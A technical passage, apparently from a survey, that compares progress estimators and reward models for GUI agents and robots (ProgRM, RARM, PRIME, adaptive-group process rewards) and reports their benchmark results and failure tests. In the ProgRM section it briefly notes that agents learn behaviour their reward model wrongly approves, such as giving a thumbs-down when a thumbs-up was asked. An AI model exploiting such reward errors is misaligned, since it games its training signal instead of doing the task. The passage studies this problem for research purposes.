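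1. For each task, the program collects all successful runs and groups the similar ones. The similarity of two runs is the length of their longest common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter run, and any two runs in a group must score above 0.6.
2. The longest common subsequence of each group becomes its recipe.
3. The program compares a run that needs labels with every recipe for the task and picks the recipe of which the run completes the largest share.
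4. The actions that match this recipe are the run's key steps. A key step that matches action number κ in a recipe of L actions gets the label κ/L.
5. Every other step gets the label of the last key step before it.

When the program groups runs, it compares typed text by meaning, so two slightly different search terms count as nearly the same action. A 7-billion-parameter language model then learns to predict the labels from the instruction, the actions so far and the current screen. The agent's reward for a step is the change in the predicted score, so the total undiscounted reward is the final score minus the first.

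### Three runs against one recipe

Suppose the browser agent has changed the delivery address in two successful runs. In both, it opens the account page, opens the address list, presses edit, types the new address and presses save. It also scrolls in one run and pauses in the other, so each run has six actions. Their similarity is 5/6, or 0.83, which puts them in the same group. The five shared actions become the recipe, and each is worth 0.2. Here are the labels for three new runs, assuming the label is 0 before the first match.

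| Step | Run that follows the recipe | Label | Run through the checkout | Label | Run that loses its work | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open account page | 0.2 | Open basket | 0 | Open account page | 0.2 |
| 2 | Scroll | 0.2 | Start checkout | 0 | Open address list | 0.4 |
| 3 | Open address list | 0.4 | Press "new address" | 0 | Press edit | 0.6 |
| 4 | Press edit | 0.6 | Type new address | 0.8 | Type new address | 0.8 |
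| 5 | Type new address | 0.8 | Press "use as default" | 0.8 | Go back without saving | 0.8 |
| 6 | Press save | 1.0 | | | | |

In the first run the scroll gets no credit, which is an improvement on the elapsed fraction. The second run also changes the address, but only the typing matches the recipe, so the label jumps from 0 to 0.8 and the three clicks that led to the form get no credit. In the third run the agent leaves the form without saving, and the typed address is lost. The label stays at 0.8 because matches can only move forward through a recipe. The second and third runs therefore end with the same label, though only the second changed the address.

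The trained estimator may be more accurate than its labels because its input also includes the screen. *PROGRM* shows a successful run in which the agent went back a page after a search, and the predicted score dropped and then recovered. Training labels never decrease within a run, so the estimator presumably learned this from screens that had low labels elsewhere. It might recognise a saved address in the same way, whatever steps led to it.

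### What the experiment showed

The experiment used 427 training tasks and 150 test tasks in the WikiHow app, where an agent has to find articles, bookmark or rate them, or answer questions about them. The agent, also a 7-billion-parameter language model, first imitated steps from the collected successes and then practised with one of three rewards. The baseline was an outcome reward model, which learns from whole runs marked as success or failure and scores a run only at the end. The other two were ProgRM with recipe labels and ProgRM with labels from milestones that the app environment reports, which few such environments do.

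| Reward | Test tasks solved | Failed runs judged successful | Successful runs judged failed | Average error at milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 88 (58.67%) | 33 of 62 | 7 of 88 | 0.171 |
| ProgRM, recipe labels | 89 (59.33%) | 11 of 61 | 3 of 89 | 0.126 |
| ProgRM, environment milestones | 93 (62.00%) | 2 of 57 | 7 of 93 | 0.036 |

The recipes solved one more task than the outcome model. Imitation alone solved 84, and a method that rewards each action for matching a recorded one solved 87. With 150 tasks and a success rate near 60%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so these gaps are weak evidence about which reward is better. Longer training with the milestone labels raised success to 67.33%, but *PROGRM* reports no equally long run with the outcome model.

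The difference in false positives is much larger. As a share of all 150 runs, the outcome model wrongly approved 22.0%, the recipe version 7.3% and the milestone version 1.3%. The successes in each row add up to that agent's own success rate, so each reward model apparently scored the agent trained on it, and the models were not compared on identical runs. The test is still useful because an agent tends to learn behaviour that its own reward model wrongly approves, and this happened less with the recipe version than with the outcome model.

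After training with the outcome model or the recipe version, agents sometimes gave an article a thumbs-down when the task asked for a thumbs-up. Both reward models gave high scores to some of these runs, which resemble successful runs in every action but the last.

The milestone errors measure how well each estimator places the intermediate steps. The reference values are the environment's milestones, spaced evenly. The third version's training labels were made the same way, so the comparison favours that version. An error of 0.126 is still more than half a step in a five-action recipe, so shared actions only roughly indicated the real milestones.

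The recipe version rejected only 3 of 89 successes, but most of those successes probably followed familiar routes, because its agent began by imitating successes from the collection that also supplied the recipes. The low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the recipe version accepts new routes.

### Rewarding a single route

In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues directly tested what happens when a reward accepts only one route. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model in a simulated phone with two versions of the reward. In the first, any run that reached the goal earned the reward. In the second, the run also had to follow a reference sequence of operations, so the agent could still take other routes but earned nothing for them.

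On 465 test tasks, the model succeeded 38.71% of the time before training, 51.61% after training with the open reward, and 41.08% after training with the reference. Requiring one route thus reduced the gain from training by about four fifths.

One group of eight attempts at deleting an alarm shows how this happens. Six attempts deleted it through the edit screen, one by a long press, and one failed. Only the long press matched the reference. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the group:

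advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With the open reward, all seven successes got an advantage of +0.354 and the failure got −2.475. With the reference, the long press got +2.475 and the other seven attempts got −0.354, so training discouraged the six other valid deletions as much as the failed attempt. In another group, the agent clicked a text box before typing, whereas the reference was to type directly. The six successes and two failures therefore all scored 0, and the agent learned nothing from the group.

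This reward is harsher than ProgRM's, which has several recipes and gives partial credit, and the evidence comes from one model in one simulator. Still, the result suggests that the worry about valid alternatives is more than theoretical. *LiteGUI* (2026) addresses this problem by listing several acceptable actions for each recorded screen and scoring the agent against the closest one, which helps only with the alternatives that were listed.

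### RARM: one demonstration and a gate

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single successful video instead of a library. Its estimator is a network that scores how well the motion in two five-frame clips matches. It trains on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, not robots. The network learns to give a high score to two clips from the same stretch of a video, and a low score when one clip comes from another stretch, another video or the same stretch played backwards.

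To score a robot's attempt, the program cuts the single demonstration video into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value equal to the fraction of the video elapsed at that point. It then finds the clip that best matches the robot's latest one. The robot may move at any speed because its clip can match any point in the demonstration.

However, there is always a best match, even when the robot is doing something the demonstration never shows, so a confidence gate filters out weak matches. For each demonstration clip, the program sets a threshold by taking the clip's highest score against the demonstration itself and subtracting 0.5. If a match scores below this threshold, the progress value doesn't change.

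The reward is 1 whenever a confident match raises progress above its previous maximum, and 0 otherwise. A robot therefore can't collect reward by undoing and redoing a step, as it can with clipped differences. It also isn't penalized for going back. On route B, progress would stay constant while the arm changed its grip and resume afterwards.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a real two-armed robot. They froze a pretrained policy, π0, which supplied the movements, and trained a small network to steer it. The table shows successes in 30 trials after 90 practice attempts.

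| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt in three stages | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The gain on shirt folding is large, plausibly because a complete fold almost never happens early in training. RARM also did best overall across nine simulated tasks. Using the raw match score as the reward, without the progress rule, worked less well.

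There is less evidence for the gate itself. Yang and colleagues counted rewards on one successful and one failed attempt at folding, using the same counting rule for every estimator. With RARM, the failed attempt earned 0.50 times as much as the successful one. With four other estimators, including Robometer and VIP, it earned between 0.82 and 0.97 times as much. Without the gate, it earned about 1.89 times as much. The gated version also learned better than an ungated one on the two simulated tasks used to compare them.

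These conditions suit a reward based on resemblance. On the real robot, the demonstration was a successful attempt by π0, and practice could only choose among movements that the frozen policy already produced. In a separate simulation test that pushed the arm off course, RARM's success rate fell from 95.6% to 78.9% after a 10 cm push and to 48.2% after a 20 cm push, while Robometer's fell from 48.8% to 34.7% and 23.7%. RARM lost a smaller share of its successes than Robometer after the 10 cm push, but both lost about half after the 20 cm push. The test measures whether a robot can return to the demonstrated method, not whether it can learn another, and Yang and colleagues describe coverage of distinct strategies as an open problem.

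### What recipes and gates can repair

Resemblance to earlier successes tracks progress when every way of finishing a task involves the same actions in the same order, and those actions reliably have the same effects. Changing an address nearly meets these conditions, since the agent has to type the new address and save it somewhere. Resemblance is misleading when a step can succeed in one run and fail in another while looking the same, or when a task has several good routes and the reward covers only some of them.

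Having several recipes solves the problem for routes that somebody has already completed. If the collection had contained the checkout run, that run alone would have formed a group, and each of its five actions would have received 0.2. But a recipe drawn from one run includes any wasted actions, so its labels are just the fraction of the run that has elapsed. The program needs at least one more, slightly different success to separate the useful steps from the rest. ProgRM also builds its recipes before practice begins, so a route that the agent discovers later has no recipe unless someone relabels the data and retrains the estimator.

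ADMIRE (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*) updates its reference during practice. A language model extracts an ordered list of milestones from a successful run and revises it when the agent finds a better route, such as using a search bar instead of scrolling. The evidence that updating helps is mixed. A 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 44.0% of one set of phone tasks and 61.1% of another, compared with 41.4% and 63.0% when the milestones were fixed and written by people. ADMIRE keeps only one list per task, so a longer but safer route can lose its milestones once the agent finds a shorter one.

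A gate addresses the opposite error, false credit for something that only looks like progress. On an unfamiliar but valid route, it replaces a possibly wrong score with no reward. Suppose the demonstration has 20 clips and the new route matches none of them until clip 16. The new route earns 5 progress rewards, compared with up to 20 for following the demonstration. Even a simple shortcut earns less, because a jump over ten clips earns 1, the same as an advance of one clip.

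A separate reward for success protects new routes. RARM's simulated tasks give a reward of 5 for success and a penalty of 0.5 per step. The penalty favours shortcuts, but it also means that a ten-step detour loses as much reward as a success earns. Whether the new route earns more total reward then depends on how heavily the designer weights the progress reward. Potential-based shaping would remove this dependence.

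### Grouping the steps of the run itself

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, judge each run without comparing it to a fixed reference. After the run ends, a language model reads the instruction and the agent's stated intention at each step, and divides the run into consecutive groups of steps that each pursue one subgoal. The checkout run might form a single group called "enter the address at checkout". A run with quite different groups could still earn full credit.

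The model then gives every action two labels: whether it worked, and how much it helped the group's subgoal. A fixed table turns the pair into a score. A completed decisive action gets 1.0, a completed useful and efficient one 0.8, a reasonable exploration 0.4, a redundant action 0.2 and a harmful one 0. Each group gets the same kind of score for its contribution to the whole task, which the model revises after seeing all the groups. The reward for an action is the product

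r = (action score) × (group score)

An action that perfectly serves a useless subgoal therefore earns little. Each step gets its own rating rather than adding to a running total of progress, so going back can earn credit. In one failed attempt to turn on a browser's Do Not Track setting, the agent opened the wrong page and then left it. The first click counted as exploration and the second as useful.

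On a benchmark of human judgements about individual steps, the method agreed with people 81.3% of the time. The same 27-billion-parameter model reached 67.3% and 70.8% with two standard prompts. Treating the whole run as one group lowered agreement to 75.7%, and using fixed windows of five screenshots lowered it to 73.7%. On a second benchmark, the method found 57.2% of the wrong steps, more than any competitor, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

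Shang and colleagues also used the ratings to train a 7-billion-parameter screen agent on tasks in a web browser, a spreadsheet and a presentation program. They added the ratings to the ordinary success signal, so a valid route never depended on the ratings alone. The agent's success rate averaged 34.5% over three runs, compared with 30.4% with the success signal alone and 31.4% with ratings from another step judge. The gain is modest, and no experiment separated runs that took unusual routes from the others, so the main support for the claim about alternative paths is the design.

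The design still relies partly on a reference, because the model writes down an expected result and a preferred process before scoring a group. Its instructions allow other routes, but an analysis of 63 mistakes traced 26 to missing knowledge of the application, which led the model to mistake a wrong path for the intended one. In one case it expected the agent to look for cookie settings in the password manager. The preference for efficient methods may also affect scores. If the browser agent checks every field before saving, the model could well call the extra checks redundant and score each one 0.2.

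## The definitions compared on the same tasks: PRIME

Tests of RECAP, SARM, Robometer and similar systems used different robots and tasks, so their success rates are little help in judging which definition of progress works best. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by training the same policy on the same four tasks with eight different progress scores. One of the eight is the paper's own, PRIME, which defines progress as a decrease in the distance the robot still has to move.

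### The shortest way to a success

PRIME is designed for the small mistakes that people make even in successful demonstrations. An operator pushing a peg into a hole may drift to one side, overshoot or stop to think, and time-based labels count all of that as progress. Identifying the unnecessary movements takes a second recording, in which someone completed the task without them.

PRIME compares recordings by building a graph, a network of points and connecting lines. Each point is one frame of a demonstration, with its camera images and the positions of the gripper's centre and two fingertips. The program connects two frames if one follows the other in the same demonstration. It also connects frames from different demonstrations if the gripper positions are close and DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, gives similar descriptions of the images. The length of each line is the movement between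 its two frames:

w = |change in gripper position| + 0.1 × |change in fingertip positions|

The remaining distance d(s) is the length of the shortest path from frame s to the end of a successful demonstration. The progress made by a stretch of 50 actions is d at its start minus d at its end.

For example, suppose the operator brings the peg 8 cm to a point over the hole, drifts 3 cm to the side, waits, comes back and pushes the peg 4 cm down. A second operator passes through the same point over the hole and pushes the peg straight in. The table shows the first demonstration. (It leaves out the fingertip term, which would lengthen each of these lines by the same 14%.)

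| Frame | Position of the peg | Elapsed fraction | Distance left, first demonstration alone | Distance left, both demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| 1 | Over the hole | 0.2 | 10 cm | 4 cm |
| 2 | 3 cm to the side | 0.4 | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 3 | Still 3 cm to the side | 0.6 | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 4 | Over the hole again | 0.8 | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| 5 | In the hole | 1.0 | 0 cm | 0 cm |

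With only the first demonstration, the distance to the goal never rises, because the graph contains no shorter path than the one the operator took. The second demonstration adds a direct path from frame 1, so frames 2 and 3 are now 3 cm farther from the goal than frame 1, although they come later. PRIME counts the drift as a loss of 3 cm, the wait as 0 and the return as a gain of 3 cm, while the elapsed fraction rises by 0.2 at each of these steps.

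The method depends on the robot being able to make the moves that link demonstrations. To check this, Wang and colleagues collected 20 new recordings, which produced more than 200 links each on average, and had the arm carry out the linked moves. Over 99.4% were feasible. The exceptions involved a held object that had rotated by less than 3°.

RECAP's estimate of the steps left averages over whoever produced the data. PRIME combines the best parts of different recordings, so it comes closer to what the best policy could do, and it measures progress in centimetres rather than steps. The unit seems to matter. On a demanding peg task, a policy trained with PRIME succeeded in 70.0% of trials. Success fell to 33.3% when every line in the graph counted as 1, which turned the distance into a number of steps. On an easier drawer task, the same change lowered success from 96.7% to 90.0%. With the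 straight-line distance to the goal instead of the graph, success was 56.7% on the peg task and 33.3% on the drawer task.

### What movement leaves out

Because the distance depends on position, a fast attempt and a slow one along the same path earn the same total, and waiting earns nothing. This works well when an operator hesitates, but some tasks require waiting. By this measure, a robot makes no progress while it holds two parts together for glue to set.

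The path length also leaves out force. Pushing a plug fully into its socket or giving a screw its last quarter turn moves the gripper very little, so the action that decides success adds almost nothing to the path. Gripping also adds little. Closing each finger by 4 cm around the mug lengthens the path by about 0.6 cm, whereas carrying the mug 60 cm adds about 68 cm. The survey by Zhang and colleagues recommends adding force and touch signals to progress models, because images can miss an unstable grasp or an early contact failure.

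Some tasks change things other than positions. When a robot wipes a stain, the arm may end a stroke where it began, with only the table changed. The graph captures this change only if the DINOv3 features of the stained and clean tables differ enough for the program to leave those frames unconnected. Otherwise the shortest path skips the wiping. The distance has no meaning for a browser agent, which has no gripper.

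A shortest path also ignores risk. If one demonstrator carried the mug by its rim and succeeded, PRIME treats a mug held by the rim as close to the shelf, even if most people who tried this dropped it. This is another form of the survivorship error. On route B, setting the mug down looks like a setback followed by a recovery.

### Eight scores in one pipeline

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the competing estimators on the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and used each one's scores to choose training data. The policy, a pretrained robot model called π0.5, learned by imitating stretches of 50 actions. The probability of picking a stretch whose score rose by r was proportional to

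exp(min(r, 0.1) / 0.05)

A rise of 0.1 therefore makes a stretch about 7.4 times as likely as one with no change, and a fall of 0.1 makes it about 7.4 times less likely.

The four tasks were opening a drawer and placing an object; putting a peg in a hole; a more precise version of the peg task; and plugging in a charger. Each task had 20 to 50 demonstrations. The "noisy" sets contained mistakes such as repeated insertion attempts, and the "expert" sets contained good demonstrations with occasional human errors. The table gives success rates in percent, with noisy data before the slash and expert data after it. ViVa, in its original form, adapts a video generator to predict value, and GSR is an earlier method that also searches a graph.

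| Score used to choose data | Drawer | Peg | Precise peg | Charger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | 87 / 100 | 33 / 87 | 20 / 67 | 10 / 47 | 38 / 75 |
| Linear time | 80 / 90 | 17 / 77 | 10 / 33 | 0 / 27 | 27 / 57 |
| RECAP | 90 / 100 | 40 / 93 | 30 / 57 | 30 / 37 | 48 / 72 |
| ViVa | 90 / 100 | 43 / 87 | 37 / 53 | 33 / 33 | 51 / 68 |
| Robometer | 93 / 100 | 50 / 90 | 37 / 90 | 30 / 23 | 53 / 76 |
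| SARM | 90 / 100 | 53 / 73 | 23 / 47 | 27 / 23 | 48 / 61 |
| ProcVLM | 90 / 100 | 47 / 87 | 43 / 67 | 33 / 27 | 53 / 70 |
| GSR | 47 / 87 | 27 / 73 | 13 / 40 | 20 / 17 | 27 / 54 |
| PRIME | 97 / 100 | 73 / 100 | 70 / 100 | 50 / 67 | 73 / 92 |

Linear time did worse than plain imitation in all eight comparisons. With exact elapsed-fraction labels, every part of a recording gets the same weight, including mistakes, and short recordings get more weight than long ones. That would explain why linear time didn't help. The extra weight on short recordings may also explain why it did worse than imitation, if the quickest operators were less precise, but the experiment doesn't test this.

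RECAP, ViVa, Robometer, SARM and ProcVLM all beat plain imitation on noisy data. Their averages, between 48% and 53%, were too close to rank. On expert data, only Robometer matched plain imitation. For most of these scores, choosing data by progress helped only when the data contained many mistakes.

PRIME came first or joint first in every column, but each figure comes from just 30 trials. At success rates near 50%, two methods must differ by about 25 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. PRIME led its closest competitor by that much in one of eight cases, the precise peg with noisy data. Its average lead on noisy data is 19 points, about three times the standard error, so the overall advantage is probably real. That calculation doesn't account for chance variation in training.

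PRIME also ran the competing methods itself, on a few dozen demonstrations per task. Robometer normally learns from a million recordings, and RECAP normally labels actions and includes the robot's own failures. The table therefore compares ways of scoring demonstrations more than it compares the published systems. The scores may also differ in scale, and a sampler setting that suits a distance may not suit a fraction of the task completed. The table omits success probability estimated from repeated attempts and VIP's discounted value.

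Since the scores only selected recorded data, the real-robot results don't show which definition makes the best reward.

### Pairs of frames and a simulated reward

Wang and colleagues also compared the estimators without training a policy. A professional data collector recorded 100 new attempts at the precise peg task, 60 of them clearly flawed, and picked out pairs of frames in which one was better. In 120 pairs, the frames came from different stages. In another 120, the difference was small but critical, such as a peg just above the hole and one that had drifted sideways. Guessing which frame was better would be right half the time. A third measure used 30 expert recordings to test how smooth the scores were, with lower numbers meaning smoother scores.

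| Estimator | Correct on stages | Correct on small differences | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear time | 73.3% | 70.0% | 8.14 |
| RECAP | 98.3% | 68.3% | 2.69 |
| ViVa | 79.2% | 40.8% | 1.74 |
| Robometer | 70.8% | 61.7% | 4.72 |
| SARM | 67.5% | 67.5% | 3.47 |
| ProcVLM | 87.5% | 67.5% | 5.50 |
| GSR | 79.2% | 65.8% | 16.01 |
| PRIME | 100.0% | 92.5% | 1.78 |

The pairs with small differences suit PRIME because its definition measures this kind of sideways drift. These pairs may be less informative about tasks where the critical difference isn't in position. The results also predict policy success poorly. Linear time was the most accurate of PRIME's competitors on small differences, yet its policies were among the worst. RECAP was far better than Robometer at ordering stages, but its policies did slightly worse on average than Robometer's.

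In simulation, a score did serve as a reward. The reward was the fall in estimated distance over each stretch of actions, plus a bonus for success. The arm learned to handle objects from a wider range of starting positions than usual, and the estimators were trained on demonstrations with deliberately added errors. The figures are averages over the second half of training in three runs.

| Reward | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
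|---|---|---|
| Success only | 54.0% ± 2.3 | 27.1% ± 1.4 |
| Linear time | 60.8% ± 6.1 | 31.1% ± 1.5 |
| PRIME | 67.4% ± 5.6 | 35.3% ± 3.1 |

PRIME's lead over linear time in familiar conditions is about as large as the spread between runs, so three runs are weak evidence that PRIME is better there. Linear time beat the success signal, although it had done worse than no score when used to choose data. This may be because the success signal gives an exploring robot very little feedback, so even a crude score helps, whereas imitation already has a recorded action to copy at every step.

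### Judging a score by frame order

Few papers train a policy with every estimator they compare. Most rely on measures that take less work, and the most common comes from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024). Its system, GVL, asks a vision-language model how complete a task is in each of 30 frames from a video. Models given the frames in order tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the quality of the attempt, so GVL shuffles the frames and tells the model only which one came first, as a starting point.

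To test GVL on more than 300 tasks without training a policy for each, Ma and colleagues measured the rank correlation between its scores and the order of the frames in the video. This value-order correlation (VOC) is 1 if every later frame has a higher score and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. It assumes that progress in an expert video always rises with time, so a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1. Shuffling the frames is meant to prevent that shortcut.

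An accurate score can have a lower VOC than the elapsed fraction. In the peg example, the elapsed fraction has a VOC of 1, while PRIME's distances, converted to scores that rise as the distance falls, have a VOC of about 0.74 because they correctly reflect the drift and the wait. Wang, Niu and colleagues, who built REMORA, avoid VOC for this reason and instead compare scores with labels that fall during mistakes.

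Two recent benchmarks included a clock, a score based only on elapsed time, for comparison. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, the clock had a VOC of 1.000, higher than the best evaluator's 0.929, but it detected none of the moments when the task went backwards. *RoboValue* got the same perfect VOC from a score that rises linearly with time. That score was also perfect on a test meant to require memory, in which the robot returns to similar-looking scenes after completing more of the task, because the later scenes are still further along in the task.

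Playing a video backwards reveals whether a reward model only tracks elapsed time, as a clock does. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added a correlation for reversed videos and combined it with VOC as a harmonic mean. A clock scores 1 forwards and −1 backwards, which makes the harmonic mean's denominator zero. *RoboValue* plays each video forwards and then backwards without a break and takes the arithmetic mean of the two correlations, so a clock gets 0.

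Other tests focus on specific moments. *Grana* checks whether a score falls within three seconds of a marked failure and rises again after the recovery. It also checks whether good moments outscore poor ones from the same subtask in different attempts. *FLORA* (2026) grades the robot's actions at 4,861 time steps, on the grounds that public benchmarks don't test whether a model can identify when a robot acts badly. Its own model found more failures than the others but also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures.

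Measuring error against labels doesn't require assuming that progress always rises, but the result is only as reliable as the labels. An estimator that reproduces t/T exactly has no error against t/T labels, even though it reports progress during a pause. When SARM's estimator was trained without rewound videos, it fitted its demonstrations slightly better but judged real attempts less accurately.

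The success rate of a trained policy is the measure closest to what users want, but Zhang and colleagues note that, besides the score, it depends on exploration, the policy's design, how the scene resets and the environment's dynamics. They conclude that a better policy doesn't by itself show that the reward measures progress faithfully. A poor policy doesn't show that the reward is inaccurate either, because an accurate estimator can be too noisy or too slow for training.

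### Six tests of what a score measures

A few tests can show which definition an estimator follows in practice. Suppose a policy puts the mug away in 40 steps, ten for each of the four stages, and succeeds nine times in ten, with every failure at the last step. Let γ be 0.99, and let the temporal-distance score be 1 − (steps left / 100), counting only successful attempts. After 20 steps, the arm is holding the mug. The elapsed fraction is 0.50, the temporal-distance score 0.80, the discounted value 0.74 (0.9 × 0.99²⁰), the success probability 0.90 and the subtask fraction 0.50.

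Most of the tests change what happens next:

- **Idling:** The arm stops for ten steps.
- **Half-speed replay:** The whole attempt takes 80 steps instead of 40.
- **Reversal:** The arm retraces its last ten steps, which puts the mug back on the counter.
- **New route:** The arm spends ten steps putting the mug down and taking a firmer grip, which raises the chance of success to 0.99.
- **Undone step:** The cupboard door swings shut in one step. Reopening it takes ten steps and works eight times in ten.
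- **Near miss:** At the last step the mug ends up on the wrong shelf, and the attempt is over.

The table shows each score before and after the event, or at normal and half speed. The elapsed fraction uses the attempt's full length, including any delay. The forecasts assume that the policy continues as usual after the event or, in the half-speed test, continues at half speed.

| Test | Elapsed fraction | Temporal distance | Discounted value | Success probability | Subtask fraction |
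|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Half-speed replay | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Reversal | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 0.67 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.25 |
| New route | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Undone step | 0.39 → 0.41 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 0.53 | 0.90 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.25 |
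| Near miss | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0 | 0.89 → 0 | 0.90 → 0 | 0.75 → 0.75 |

During the pause, only the elapsed fraction rises, because the other four depend on the state, which hasn't changed. (With a time limit, the success probability would eventually fall.) But a trained estimator's score also rises if its steps-left labels come from a recording that contains the pause, because those labels count down from 30 to 20 while nothing happens. For this reason the PRIME paper groups RECAP with linear time. PRIME's distance stays the same during the pause.

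Half-speed replay tests whether a score penalizes slowness. Temporal distance and discounted value fall, but the others don't. PRIME's distance also stays the same because the arm follows the same path.

Reversal is harder to interpret. A drop is correct for temporal distance, discounted value and subtask fraction, but an accurate success probability stays at 0.90 because the policy can pick the mug up again. Failing a reversal test is therefore a fault in estimators that claim to measure how much of the task is complete, but not necessarily in others. In *RoboValue*, TOPReward with the 32-billion-parameter model had a VOC of 94 out of 100 but scored 25 when the video also ran backwards. Robometer, which trains on rewound videos, scored 86 and 89, respectively.

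On the new route, the success probability rises by 0.09 and the discounted value by 0.07. Temporal distance dips to 0.75 while the mug is on the counter, then returns to its starting value, and the subtask fraction dips to 0.25. The elapsed fraction rises throughout only because time is passing. *RoboValue* includes a related test of whether a subtask earns similar credit when the robot does the subtasks in a different valid order. The best model scored 67 and the straight-line clock scored 75, so a high score on this test alone doesn't show that an estimator handles alternative routes.

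When the step is undone, how far discounted value and success probability drop depends on how hard the damage is to repair. The subtask fraction does not account for this difficulty. Liang and colleagues found that Robometer detected more than half of the moments when a robot lost something it had achieved. VLAC-Cut, the best specialized single-camera evaluator at detecting setbacks in general, detected few of these moments.

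In the near miss, the three forecasts fall to zero, the subtask fraction still includes credit for three stages, and the elapsed fraction reaches 1 at the moment of failure. Liang and colleagues tested failures of this kind, such as a switch that doesn't flip or an object in the wrong place. At least half of these failed attempts scored as high as a typical completed one with TOPReward and VLAC-Cut, but few did with Robometer. General-purpose models detected dropped objects much more often than wrong placements, which look like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.
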